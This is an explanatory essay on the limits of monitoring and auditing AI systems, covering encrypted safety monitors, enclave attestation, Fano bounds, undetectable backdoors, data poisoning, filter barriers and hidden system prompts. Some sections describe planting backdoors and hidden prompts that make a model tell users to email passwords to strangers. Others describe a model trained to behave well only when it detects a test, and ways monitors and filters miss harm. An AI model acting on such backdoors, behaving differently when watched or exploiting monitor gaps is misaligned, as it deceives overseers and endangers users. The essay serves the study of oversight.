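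OpenAI announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. Automated software examines related interactions together, while their content stays on the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI is also developing a version that stores the content on its own infrastructure, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. The customer receives the full alert, but OpenAI receives only its category and severity, so OpenAI relies on the verdicts of a monitor with access to far more information than OpenAI has. If the customer disputes an alert, it can show OpenAI the content.

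### When a seal reveals nothing

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave a precise definition of a perfect seal in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). Their condition, noninterference, requires that one group's actions have no effect on what another group can see. In terms of probability, the output Y must be independent of the secret X:

P(y | x) = P(y) for every x and y

The mutual information between X and Y is then zero. The assistant with the secret line about travel insurance meets this condition in the spreadsheet conversation but not overall, because the line can change its answer to a question about insurance.

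Encrypted reasoning does not satisfy noninterference either. Customers pay for every reasoning token, so the bill shows roughly how much the model wrote. The answer also carries some information about the reasoning that produced it, and reasoning that affected nothing the customer could see would be useless to them. An observer who cannot read the reasoning may still learn something about what the model was doing.

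A channel cannot hide a secret perfectly from an observer and also let that observer recover it completely. Noninterference means that seeing the output Y never reduces the observer's uncertainty about the secret X, so H(X|Y) = H(X). Complete recovery means that no uncertainty remains, so H(X|Y) = 0. Both can be true only if H(X) = 0, in which case there was no secret. Encryption cannot change this, so a vendor who promises both must be referring to different observers or different secrets.

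A hospital may want to hide its patients' names from a provider that wants to know whether anyone is writing malware. Both may get what they want, because a verdict about malware can be independent of the names. Their aims conflict if the provider wants to know whether the hospital has sent data about a particular patient, because the answer would reveal what the hospital wants to hide.

A limited verdict still reveals something. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit. A system with ten alert categories and four severity levels could send 41 different signals, counting "no alert", and each would carry at most 5.4 bits. Someone who could choose what the monitor looks for and run it repeatedly could extract a long secret a few bits at a time. The customer therefore needs to know what the monitor's code can test for.

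### Putting the monitor inside an enclave

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts. The machine's owner can start a program there but cannot inspect it while it runs. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that Apple, Google and Meta already run AI models in systems built on this idea.

A monitor can run in an enclave too. The agent's prompts and outputs enter encrypted, and the monitor decrypts and examines them, then releases its verdict. As long as the monitor's code releases nothing else, the provider learns whether there is a problem without reading the conversation.

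Attestation lets outsiders check which code is running. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of the loaded program and signs it with a key tied to the chip. The customer checks the signature, then compares the hash with the hash of a program it has already inspected. If they match, the customer sends the decryption key to the enclave. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes using the same procedure to protect a model's weights, which the enclave can decrypt only after both sides have passed the check.

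Large models need specialised chips, which complicates the design. A whitepaper on confidential inference from Anthropic describes two approaches. One uses an AI chip with its own enclave support, and the other extends the protection from an enclave on the main processor to the AI chip. The paper also treats the environment in which developers build the enclave's software as part of the system. The build environment matters because a matching hash shows only that the expected program ran. Someone still has to read the source code and confirm that it produces that program.

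Attestation also cannot show that the monitor received everything. An enclave that examined half of an agent's sessions would produce the same valid signature as one that examined all of them. The designers could ensure that the monitor receives every prompt by running the model in the same enclave. Even then, the monitor would miss anything a script did on the customer's machine that was not sent back to the model.

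Users also have to trust more than the code. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the abuse-monitoring system among the parties users must rely on. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's team for privacy-preserving infrastructure, argues that enclaves and attestation can improve both safety and privacy, but names appeals, incidents and software updates as unsolved difficulties. Each update changes the hash, so somebody has to inspect the new version before customers can trust it.

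OpenAI's announcement of Private Safety Processing explains who controls the content and what OpenAI receives, but does not mention enclaves or attestation. Customers who want to verify that only the category and severity leave the system need more evidence, such as an attestation they can check themselves or an audit of the software.

### Logging duties in European law

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, providers must keep those logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. *Record keeping*, a guide to these duties, explains that Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for companies that use a high-risk system in their work.

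These logging duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent usually falls outside both lists, but an agent that ranks job applicants would probably fall under Annex III.

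The law covers only logs under a company's control. A firm that builds a hiring agent on a rented model needs its own logs to meet a six-month retention duty, because the model provider's standard records last only 30 days. The firm can log prompts, tool calls and results, but it can store the model's raw reasoning only in encrypted form. Article 12 requires logs of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system's operation, but does not specify much of the detail. A company could keep logs for six months without recording activations or traffic from the scripts its agent ran.

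## Calculating the most that outputs can reveal

Once an observer has chosen a target and listed the channels, a short calculation can sometimes show that no analysis of the record could determine the target. The calculation uses entropy, which measures the observer's uncertainty about the target, and mutual information, which measures how much the record reduces that uncertainty.

### Analysis cannot add information

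Let X be the hidden state, Y the record the observer receives, and Z the result of analysing that record, such as a risk score or a verdict. If the analysis depends on X only through Y, then:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

This is the data processing inequality, and it holds for every possible analysis, including one with unlimited computing power. Scarlett and Cevher (2019) give a short proof in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*. Extra information never increases uncertainty on average, so an analyst who has both the result Z and the record Y is at least as well informed about X as one who has only Z. But Z came from Y, so it adds no information about X for someone who already has Y. The uncertainty about X given Z alone is therefore at least as large as the uncertainty given Y.

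Someone told only that a die roll was even cannot work out the exact number, however long they think. Similarly, a better language model may find things in a log that a weaker one missed, but it cannot recover information the log does not contain. Adding more monitors that read the same log does not raise this limit, but recording another channel can.

The limit assumes that the analysis depends on X only through Y. If a customer's monitor reads only a summary of a model's reasoning, its verdict cannot carry more information about the reasoning than the summary does. If the monitor also reads the agent's tool calls, Y has to include both the summary and the tool calls. If an auditor chooses each question after seeing the last answer, Y has to include the questions as well as the answers.

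### Guessing one state out of a million

Suppose the observer wants to name the exact state, which is one of M equally likely values. Fano's inequality gives a minimum for the probability that the guess is wrong:

P(error) ≥ 1 − (I(X;Y) + 1) / log₂ M

To see why, suppose the observer has guessed the state and someone then wants to find the true one. Checking whether the guess is right takes at most 1 bit. If it is wrong, finding the true state takes at most another log₂ M bits, so the average uncertainty after the guess is at most 1 + P(error) × log₂ M. By the data processing inequality, this uncertainty is also at least log₂ M − I(X;Y). Combining these two bounds gives the formula.

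Let the hidden state be one of 2²⁰ values, or 1,048,576, so that its entropy is 20 bits. The observer sees one of 16 labels, which can carry at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Then:

P(error) ≥ 1 − (4 + 1) / 20 = 75%

Direct counting gives a much stricter limit. The observer's best strategy is to choose one guess for each label, so they can guess at most 16 of the states correctly. The best possible success rate is 16 in 1,048,576, or 1 in 65,536.

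Fano's limit is looser because it has to hold for every record that carries 4 bits on average. One such record reveals all 20 bits a fifth of the time and nothing otherwise, so an observer who has it would be wrong about 80% of the time, which is close to Fano's 75%. Sixteen labels cannot reveal all 20 bits a fifth of the time, but Fano's formula does not use the number of labels. Counting is usually better when an output has few possible values, and Fano's inequality is useful when the outputs are too numerous or noisy to count.

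More labels can help if they depend on different parts of the state, but repeating the same label adds no information. Four labels have 65,536 possible combinations, so the success rate could reach 1 in 16, and five could be enough to identify the state every time.

An observer may also need only an approximate answer. Suppose a guess counts as correct if the true state is among the 1,024 states closest to it. Scarlett and Cevher show that one can then replace M with M/1,024, which lowers Fano's minimum error from 75% to 50%. But 16 guesses cover at most 16,384 states, so direct counting still limits the success rate to about 1.6%.

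### Detecting a property without knowing the state

One of the 16 labels could still indicate a yes-or-no property perfectly. Suppose the system shows the sixteenth label whenever it is copying data to an outside server, and one of the other fifteen whenever it is not. The observer has almost no chance of naming the exact state, but can always tell whether the system is copying data. An observer who can't recover the state may therefore still be able to detect the property. However, the number of labels limits only how much they can reveal, not which facts they reveal. The labels could just as easily depend only on the time of day, in which case the observer would learn nothing about copying.

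The simple form of Fano's inequality is no use for yes-or-no questions, because its minimum error falls below zero when M is 2. For two equally likely answers, Scarlett and Cevher use a more exact form:

H₂(P(error)) ≥ 1 − I(X;Y)

Here H₂(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. For the assistant that may have a secret line about travel insurance, suppose the user thinks the line is as likely to be there as not. The assistant names the partner firm in 90% of its answers about insurance if the line is there, and in 10% if it isn't. One answer then carries 1 − H₂(0.1), or about 0.53, bits of information about whether the line is there, so a guess based on that answer will be wrong at least 10% of the time. The user can reach this minimum by guessing that the line is there exactly when the answer names the firm.

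If the user asks in three separate conversations and goes with the majority answer, the error falls to 2.8%. Asking in more conversations can make the error as small as the user likes. It never reaches zero, because either version of the assistant could produce any series of answers, so this kind of monitoring can become very reliable but not complete.

A low error rate can also be misleading when violations are rare. If one session in a thousand contains a violation, a monitor that never raises an alarm misses every violation but is wrong in only 0.1% of sessions.

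### Storage space is not entropy

A model's internal state has room for far more bits than an output token can carry, but this doesn't show that almost everything in the state is lost. Suppose one layer produces a vector of 4,096 activations of 16 bits each. The vector has room for 65,536 bits, while a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 bits, or about 16.6. The token can therefore carry about one part in 4,000 of the vector's capacity, but that capacity may be much larger than the amount of information the vector actually contains.

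But the vector would have an entropy of 65,536 bits only if every pattern of activations were equally likely. Its entropy depends on what the observer already knows. If the observer can recompute the vector exactly from the weights and the input, its entropy is zero, and the observer doesn't need the token to learn anything about it.

If the observer knows the weights and the whole input except whether the secret line is present, only two vectors are possible. The entropy is then at most 1 bit, and a single token might reveal which vector it is. If the unknown part is a system prompt of 500 tokens, the entropy is at most 500 × 16.6, or about 8,300 bits. In practice it is much less, because instructions are ordinary sentences rather than random tokens. An estimate of what the observer doesn't know should therefore start with the unknown inputs, not the size of the network.

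The 16.6 bits for a token is also a maximum. When a model samples its tokens, part of the variation comes from the random draw and carries no information about the model's state. If the next token has a 70.5% chance of being "window", 26% of being "program" and 3.5% of being "door", someone who knows the state perfectly is still uncertain about the token by about 1 bit.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

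These limits apply even to an observer with unlimited computing power. Real observers may do much worse when the answer would take too long to compute, such as when recovering a system prompt from its hash. Some of the clearest results concern backdoors, which make a model behave differently in response to a particular trigger.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses as its main example a bank that pays another firm to train a loan-approval model. The paper proves that a dishonest firm could plant a backdoor that no efficient test would find. If the bank can only send inputs and read outputs, the firm could do this to any model, as long as secure digital signatures exist. Even if the bank had a clean version of the model to compare, it could not feasibly find an input on which the two versions differ.

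The result is narrower if the bank can read the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for two training methods, one of which produces networks with a single hidden layer. They assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems. The Alignment Project notes that one of these results needs a network with a special algebraic structure, and lists a more general method as an open problem. Other researchers have extended the result to some language models by assuming a powerful form of obfuscation, which scrambles a program to hide how it works. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes that approach as far from practical.

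Bogdanov and colleagues study deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix, with restrictions on the later layers and the inputs. They show that a trainer can plant a backdoor in such a network while barely changing the probability of any particular set of weights. Every network of this kind has pairs of different inputs with unusually similar outputs, and the backdoor is the trainer's knowledge of how to produce them. The weights reveal almost nothing about whether the trainer has that knowledge, so even unlimited computing power would hardly help an auditor tell a backdoored network from an honest one. The theorem does not cover typical language models, which learn their first layer during training.

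A monitor has one advantage over these auditors, because it sees the trigger when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study this situation as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). An attacker receives a random trigger and alters a function so that its answer changes on the trigger and on very few other inputs. The defender then gets either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which.

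A defender with unlimited computing power can learn from random examples how the function normally behaves, predict its answer to the new input and compare the prediction with the actual answer. Christiano and colleagues show that this works if the altered inputs are rare enough. How rare they must be depends on how flexible the class of functions is. With realistic computing power, no defence works for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, again assuming strong obfuscation. The defender has the same information in both cases but fails in the second because the computation is too hard. Simpler functions can be easy to defend. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, checking an input takes no longer than running the tree once.

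Defenders have a better chance against data poisoning, the most common way to plant a backdoor. The attacker adds examples to the training data that teach the model to respond to a trigger. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that if training can teach the model the rule for recognising triggers, a defender can learn the rule in the same way. The defender needs access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn would therefore also be too hard for the attacker to install. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule both succeeded when the secret rule was easy, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

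This preprint covers reconstructing a rule, not detecting that one exists. A defender who has never seen a trigger has no examples to learn from. The preprint also doesn't cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights or tamper with the random numbers used in training, as attackers do in Goldwasser and colleagues' results for auditors who can read the weights.

How much these results matter for a particular model depends largely on who trained it. A dishonest trainer can create the worst case on purpose, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce a cryptographic backdoor by accident. A company that controlled its own data, code and random numbers therefore faces much less risk than one that downloaded weights from a stranger. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that trainers could prove they followed an agreed procedure with honestly chosen random numbers. They warn that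 this would take considerably more computing than the training itself and would be much harder to arrange when the customer also relies on the trainer's expertise.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

A filter is a monitor that can block a prompt before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, prove that for some models no input filter can work if it runs much faster than the model. They assume that one-way functions and time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a message that anyone can open after a set amount of computation. The model has time for computation that the filter does not, so the filter cannot tell some harmful prompts from harmless ones.

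Their result for output filters holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model, but only if the harm is very hard to recognise. Their example is a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. If harm is easy to recognise in an answer, they note, building an output filter is trivial.

Ball and colleagues prove that no filter outside a model works for every model, which is a narrower result than their conclusion that such filters cannot make a model safe. Their proofs use models designed for the purpose, and a particular assistant may be much easier to filter. Still, the gap in computing power between filter and model is realistic, because companies often use small filters to save time and money. A monitor that reviews sessions afterwards, like the one OpenAI uses for its internal coding agents, can spend longer on each session and see what the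 agent did, so it may catch harm that a fast input filter would miss, though too late to prevent it.

### Questions that no checker can always answer

No algorithm can answer certain questions, even with complete information and unlimited time. For example, an agent might run a program and delete the backups if the program ever finishes. A checker that could always predict whether such an agent would delete the backups could also predict whether any given program would finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. Rice's theorem extends his result to every non-trivial question about what a program computes.

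*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) uses this theorem to argue that no procedure for certifying AI systems can be sound, complete and fast at once. "Sound" and "complete" here mean nearly the opposite of what they mean in runtime verification, because the procedure issues certificates instead of alarms. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system, so it misses no violations. A complete procedure never rejects an aligned system, so it raises no false alarms.

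Agarwal acknowledges that Rice's theorem does not apply to a language model with a fixed context window and finite precision. Such a model has finitely many possible inputs, so a checker could in principle try them all. This is infeasible in practice, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different inputs of 1,000 tokens. Real models are hard to check because verifying neural networks is NP-hard, which means that no fast method can handle every network unless P equals NP, though particular networks may be much easier. Agarwal notes that existing tools can give exact answers for moderate-sized components such as embedded controllers, and that faster tools can certify a network's behaviour over a limited range of inputs.

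In a small experiment, Agarwal used one of the faster tools to check a network with 32 hidden units. The tool certified the desired behaviour over as much as 49% of the target region, but was inconclusive when the area reached 64%. The inconclusive result is weak evidence for the theorem, because the network had reached only 95% accuracy in training and may have misbehaved somewhere in the larger area. If it did, a sound tool could not have certified that area.

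Agarwal also argues that any finite set of tests leaves gaps where a system could misbehave. The paper's example is a classifier that outputs 1 when its input exceeds a threshold, and counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. If no test input lies between 0.04 and 0.06, the tests cannot distinguish an aligned classifier with a threshold of 0.04 from a misaligned one with a threshold of 0.06. But the threshold is the classifier's only parameter, so anyone who can read it can tell whether the classifier is aligned. The argument therefore applies only to auditors who cannot read the weights. The paper's overall conclusion doesn't depend on this argument, because the NP-hardness result already rules out a procedure that is sound, complete and fast for every network, unless P equals NP.

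These results apply to procedures that must work for a whole class of systems, but an auditor usually has one question about one system. The theorems don't prevent a regulator who can obtain an assistant's system prompt from correctly determining whether it favours a partner firm. A vendor who claims to have a fast checker that is never wrong about any property of any model is almost certainly mistaken, but a claim about one model, one property and a stated range of inputs could be true, and the auditor has to judge it on the evidence.

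## Testing whether different internal states give the same output

An auditor can find out how much a model's output reveals about its hidden state by changing that state and checking whether the output changes. Liu and colleagues formalized this test and ran it on two language models. They also proved that the test is unnecessary for some models because the visible text determines the state.

### A window that fills with visible text

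In their analysis, the model's state is the text in its context window, which holds a fixed number of tokens. Each new token goes in at the end and pushes out the oldest one. Suppose the window holds four tokens, and the observer can't see the four it starts with:

| Tokens written | Contents of the window |
|---|---|
| 0 | ? ? ? ? |
| 1 | ? ? ? close |
| 2 | ? ? close the |
| 3 | ? close the file |
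| 4 | close the file now |

After four steps the observer has read every token in the window and can reconstruct the current state. The same proof applies to a window of any length and does not depend on how the network works. It would also hold if the model sampled its tokens, because the observer sees each token the model outputs.

This theorem offers limited reassurance because it treats the visible text as the state. Someone who has read the whole window still can't calculate the activations without the weights. The theorem also assumes that the model computes everything afresh from the window, but software that drops old text and reuses activations from the key-value cache could carry traces of the dropped text forward. Most products also keep the system prompt at the top of the input, so the window never fills completely with visible text.

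The proof also fails if the model feeds a vector (a list of numbers) back into its window in place of a token. Liu and colleagues prove that some models of this kind are neither observable nor reconstructible. A simple example is a program whose state is a number x between 0 and 1. At every step it replaces x with 1 − x and displays "ok". If it starts at 0.8, it alternates between 0.8 and 0.2, and if it starts at 0.6, it alternates between 0.6 and 0.4, but the observer sees only "ok" in both cases. The theorem shows that such models can exist, not how much a trained model that reasons in vectors would hide.

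A hidden system prompt causes a similar problem. Liu and colleagues represent it as an extra slot in the window. The user can't see this slot, and it never drops out. It can influence every token the model writes, but the influence may be too small to change any of them.

### The test, step by step

1. Choose a user prompt and a number of output tokens to record.
2. List the possible contents of the hidden slot.
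3. Run the model once with each of them and record the output.
4. Group together all the contents that gave exactly the same output.
5. Count the members of the largest group.

If every group has one member, an observer can always identify the hidden contents from the output, at least for that prompt and that list. If any group is larger, some outputs will match more than one possibility. A user worried about secret instructions wants small groups, while a company protecting its system prompt wants large ones.

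A quick calculation can sometimes make the test unnecessary. The output can identify every hidden state only if there are at least as many possible outputs as possible states. With a vocabulary of V tokens and an output of τ tokens, this means:

V^τ ≥ number of possible hidden states

Suppose the hidden slot holds the average of ten different tokens' vectors. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10⁴³ such combinations, so the observer needs at least nine output tokens to tell them all apart. Having enough output tokens doesn't guarantee that the observer can distinguish the hidden states. For example, one token has more than enough possible values to distinguish 100 hidden prompts, but the model may produce the same token for all of them.

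### Results on GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B

Liu and colleagues tested four kinds of hidden slot on GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B. They used 20 to 100 sentences from a collection of film reviews as user prompts. The models used greedy decoding, and the researchers recorded up to 100 output tokens. The last two columns give the largest group as a share of all candidates.

| Hidden slot | What the observer doesn't know | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2-7B |
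|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed token | Which of 100 tokens it is | 35% | 20% |
| A fixed vector, the average of ten random tokens | Which vector it is | 70% | 15% |
| One-step memory, a blend of the m likeliest tokens from the last step | The value of m, from 1 to 20 | 80% | 30% |
| Fading memory, a running average of those blends | The value of m, from 1 to 20 | No figure given | No figure given |

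None of the four was observable. In the two memory designs, the observer could not always work out how the memory operated, even though the observer knew what the slot contained at the start.

Repetition may be one reason for GPT-2's high figures. In one of the paper's examples, which used a one-step memory, every value of m from 3 to 19 made GPT-2 repeat the sentence "I am not sure if they can". The values 1, 2 and 20 each gave a different output, so the largest group had 17 of the 20 candidates. Small models often fall into loops like this under greedy selection, and the outputs of two runs stuck in the same loop may never diverge, however long the observer waits. A current model that rarely loops might have lower figures.

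The size of the largest group of tokens that share an output is a worst-case measure, so it is a poor guide to how often an observer would guess correctly. In a set of 100 hidden tokens whose largest group has 35, the other 65 might each produce their own output, and the observer's best guesses would then be right for 66 of the 100. If the other 65 instead fall into groups of 35 and 30, the best guesses are right for only three.

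In these experiments, almost every hidden prompt produced its own sequence of activations, even when the output text was identical. Liu and colleagues point out that whoever sets the hidden prompt can therefore control internal activity that the user can't detect.

Group size also matters less when the target is narrower. An auditor who only wants to know whether the prompt contains the secret line about travel insurance can accept a group of 35 prompts if none of them contains it, but not a group of two if only one does.

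The percentages may not carry over to current products. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and LLaMA-2-7B from 2023, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a newer model. Real system prompts are also much longer than one token. The 100 candidates are a tiny fraction of the instructions a company could write, and a longer list might contain many more that share an output.

### Choosing a prompt that exposes differences

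A film-review sentence isn't designed to tell hidden tokens apart, so Liu and colleagues also searched for the user prompt that does this best. They could not optimise the model's output tokens directly, because a small change to the prompt usually leaves the top choice unchanged. Instead, they adjusted the prompt to make the model's next-token probabilities differ as much as possible between pairs of hidden tokens, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

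On GPT-2 with 1,000 candidate tokens, the optimised prompt cut the largest group to about 1% of the candidates, or roughly ten. It easily beat simple alternatives such as an empty prompt, a new line or "Print the first token:". But an observer who saw the output shared by those ten would still have about 3.3 bits of uncertainty (log₂ 10). It remains open whether a better prompt could separate every candidate. In the 2024 version of the paper, Liu and colleagues say they used a one-token prompt and tuned it only on the first output token, so there may be room for improvement.

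Ordinary users could not use this method. Finding the optimised prompt requires access to the weights, and the prompt is a vector that matches no real token, so users could not type it into a chat window. The method also worked less well on the memory designs than on fixed slots. An auditor with white-box access could use it, but might then be able to read the hidden prompt directly or recover it from the activations.

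But users can narrow the list of candidates by asking several questions. The published test fixes one user prompt at a time, so it doesn't measure how quickly the list would shrink.

### Outputs that agree and then diverge

The hidden prompts that Liu and colleagues built were vectors. The researchers optimised each one so that the model would match its ordinary output for a set number of tokens and then produce a text they had chosen. This took less than ten minutes on old consumer graphics cards.

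Two outputs that match at first may differ later. When LLaMA-2-7B is asked whether large language models are dangerous, its answer begins with the same definition of a language model whether the hidden slot is original or altered. With the altered slot, the answer then includes an instruction to visit a link. In another example, the model's advice on protecting a password ends with an instruction to email the password to a stranger. The weights are unchanged, so an auditor who inspected only the weights would find nothing.

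The change can also depend on whether the model is being tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives the example of two agents that cross a grid containing lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts but only half the time in real use. Both agents pass every test, although one avoids lava everywhere and the other avoids it when it sees many guardrails and otherwise takes a shortcut.

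Santos-Grueiro proves that no behavioural test can distinguish two systems that act identically throughout the test. This follows almost immediately from the assumptions, so the important question is whether real models behave this way. To demonstrate that one can, he fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to comply when its prompt contained an explicit sign of evaluation and to behave differently otherwise. The experiment shows that developers can train such a model on purpose, but not that ordinary training produces one.

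The paper also derives a limit on how far behaviour can change. Let R be whether the model is in a test or in real use, with each equally likely, and let Z be everything the model can observe. The probability of any action can then differ between the two settings by at most:

√(2 × I(Z;R))

If the model's observations carry 0.01 bits of information about whether it is in a test, the difference is at most about 14 percentage points. If the model can tell for certain from its observations whether it is in a test, the formula gives a number above 1, which sets no limit. Making tests resemble real use therefore gives the auditor a guaranteed limit on the difference, though even one percentage point could be serious if the action is deleting a company's backups.

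### Comparing systems whose output is random

Many products sample their tokens, a case Liu and colleagues left to future work. Comparing single outputs is not enough under sampling, because the same hidden prompt can produce different texts and different hidden prompts can produce the same text by chance. Two hidden states are indistinguishable if every possible output has the same probability under both.

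An observer who knows those probabilities can update an estimate with each token. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, a 2026 paper, describes an experiment of this kind. A language model writes ordinary-looking text while a hidden variable moves among eight states, each of which shifts the model's activations and so its token probabilities. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) compares its results with an ideal observer, who knows how the variable moves and how likely each token is in each state. After seeing token x, this observer calculates:

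new b(j) ∝ Σᵢ b(i) × T(i,j) × pⱼ(x)

Here b(i) is the current probability of state i, T(i,j) is the chance of moving from state i to state j, and pⱼ(x) is the chance of writing x in state j. The symbol ∝ means the observer rescales the results to add up to 1. If the state never changes and each token is twice as likely in one state as in another, ten tokens turn even odds into 1,024 to 1. The observer can be certain only if the text would have been impossible in every other state. The ideal observer in the experiment therefore gets eight probabilities instead of one definite answer.

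In practice, observers rarely know these probabilities, but they can compare two systems by sampling from both. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a way to detect whether a provider has changed its model. The user sends the same prompt to both versions many times, asks for a single token, and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values can vary even when nothing has changed, as they did for GPT-4.1, so the method pools the results and repeatedly splits them at random into two groups. It then checks whether the difference between the versions is unusually large compared with the differences between the random groups.

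Some providers don't reveal token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) compares two versions of a model using only the tokens they produce, with the sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at its minimum. At that setting, a model picks among the tokens tied for the highest probability. If one version produces a token that the other never does, the two versions differ.

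Both methods could in principle reveal a change to a hidden system prompt as well as a change to the model. But the user needs a baseline from before the change, so if the line about travel insurance was there from the first day, they have nothing to compare against. A difference also wouldn't show what changed, and a result of "no difference" applies only to the prompts the user tried.

### Models with a separate memory

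The theorem about the context window does not cover every language model. Mamba models, for example, update a separate hidden state with each token, and this state can retain information after the text that supplied it is gone. Someone with the weights and the complete text can recompute the state, but recent text alone may not determine it.

Researchers have begun to apply control theory to these models. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) uses an influence score to estimate how strongly a token affects later outputs through the hidden state. According to the survey *When control meets large language models* (2026), the sparse Mamba family builds observability into the matrices that update and read the state. This may help an engineer who can measure each layer's output, but it doesn't give the same guarantee to a user, who sees only the tokens chosen at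 the end.

### Beliefs that behaviour leaves open

Even a complete record of an AI system's decisions may not determine what it would do in a new setting. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study this problem for a system that acts as if it had a model of cause and effect and chose whatever that model predicts will work best. They call the model's predictions the system's beliefs, without claiming that the system actually thinks this way.

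Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Blood pressure has two possible levels, and 40% of patients are naturally at level 1. The AI knows exactly how well each treatment works for its current patients. A hospital then wants to use it for people who take a second drug that fixes everyone's blood pressure at level 1. Two different sets of beliefs fit the record perfectly:

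| Predicted success | First set of beliefs | Second set of beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| A, current patients | 40% | 40% |
| B, current patients | 60% | 60% |
| A, everyone at level 1 | 20% | 80% |
| B, everyone at level 1 | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first set would choose B for the new patients, and one with the second would choose A. The record shows how the treatments work for people who are naturally at level 1, but neither it nor more records of the same kind would show what would happen to the other 60% if a drug moved them there.

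Behaviour still narrows the possibilities. In this example, the predicted success of B minus that of A, with everyone at level 1, must be at least:

P(level 1 and B succeeds) + P(level 1 and A fails) − 1

The first probability assumes that everyone receives B, and the second that everyone receives A. With the current patients this gives 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, so the AI might prefer A. But suppose 90% of patients were naturally at level 1, and that B worked for all of them and A for half. The minimum would be 0.9 + 0.45 − 1 = 0.35, and an observer could be sure that the AI would not choose A. Predictions are therefore safer when the new situation resembles one that was common in the record.

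Bellot and colleagues show that records from several environments can narrow the range further, especially if somebody has deliberately changed the relevant variables in some of them. If the observer knows that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, they can't rule out any decision. The same is true if they have no idea how the AI's real goal relates to the results in the record.

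The limits also depend on which belief the observer wants to know. One definition of fairness asks whether the AI believes that a person would have had the same result as a member of another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour alone can never show that an AI believes its decisions are unfair by this definition, or even that it believes they are close to fair. An observer can learn more about the AI's beliefs about harm. In the medical example, the AI could believe that anywhere from 0% to 40% of all current patients would have been helped by A but are not helped by B.

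*General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that any agent able to handle a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's policy, the rule that determines its action in each situation. This is compatible with the previous result, though the two may seem opposed, because a policy covering many goals contains much more information than a record of choices made for one goal. An auditor who can set the agent new goals may therefore learn things about its beliefs that someone who only watches it work cannot.

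## Rebuilding hidden inputs and activations from a record

An observer who can't work out a model's internal state from its output may be able to rebuild it from other records. The observer can rebuild the most with the model's weights and the complete text, and less with saved activations, next-token probabilities or only the output text.

### Replaying a recorded input

Anyone with the weights and every input token can replay a session by running the model again on the recorded text to recompute its activations. The investigator gives the model the recorded prompt and answer as one text, and the model computes the activations for every position in a single pass, without generating the answer again. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) notes that processing text this way is often three to five times as fast as generating it, because the hardware can work on many tokens at once.

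Replay also saves storage, because a token ID fits in 3 bytes, while one layer with 4,096 16-bit activations produces about 8 kilobytes per token.

Replaying a recorded text requires all of the text. If the system prompt is missing, the recomputed activations will be those of a different conversation. The random seed, the number that fixes a model's random draws, isn't needed because the record already shows which token each draw produced. Anthropic could replay a session of the coding agent built on Claude Fable 5.1 as long as it kept the full text, including the reasoning, and that version of the weights. The software company that built the agent could not, because it has neither the weights nor the raw reasoning.

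### Why the recomputed numbers differ slightly

Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that results vary mainly because batch size varies, rather than because a chip's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, as is commonly thought. A server processes several users' requests together, and the batch size affects how the software splits up long sums. The same batch gives exactly the same numbers every time, but users can't control who else is using the server.

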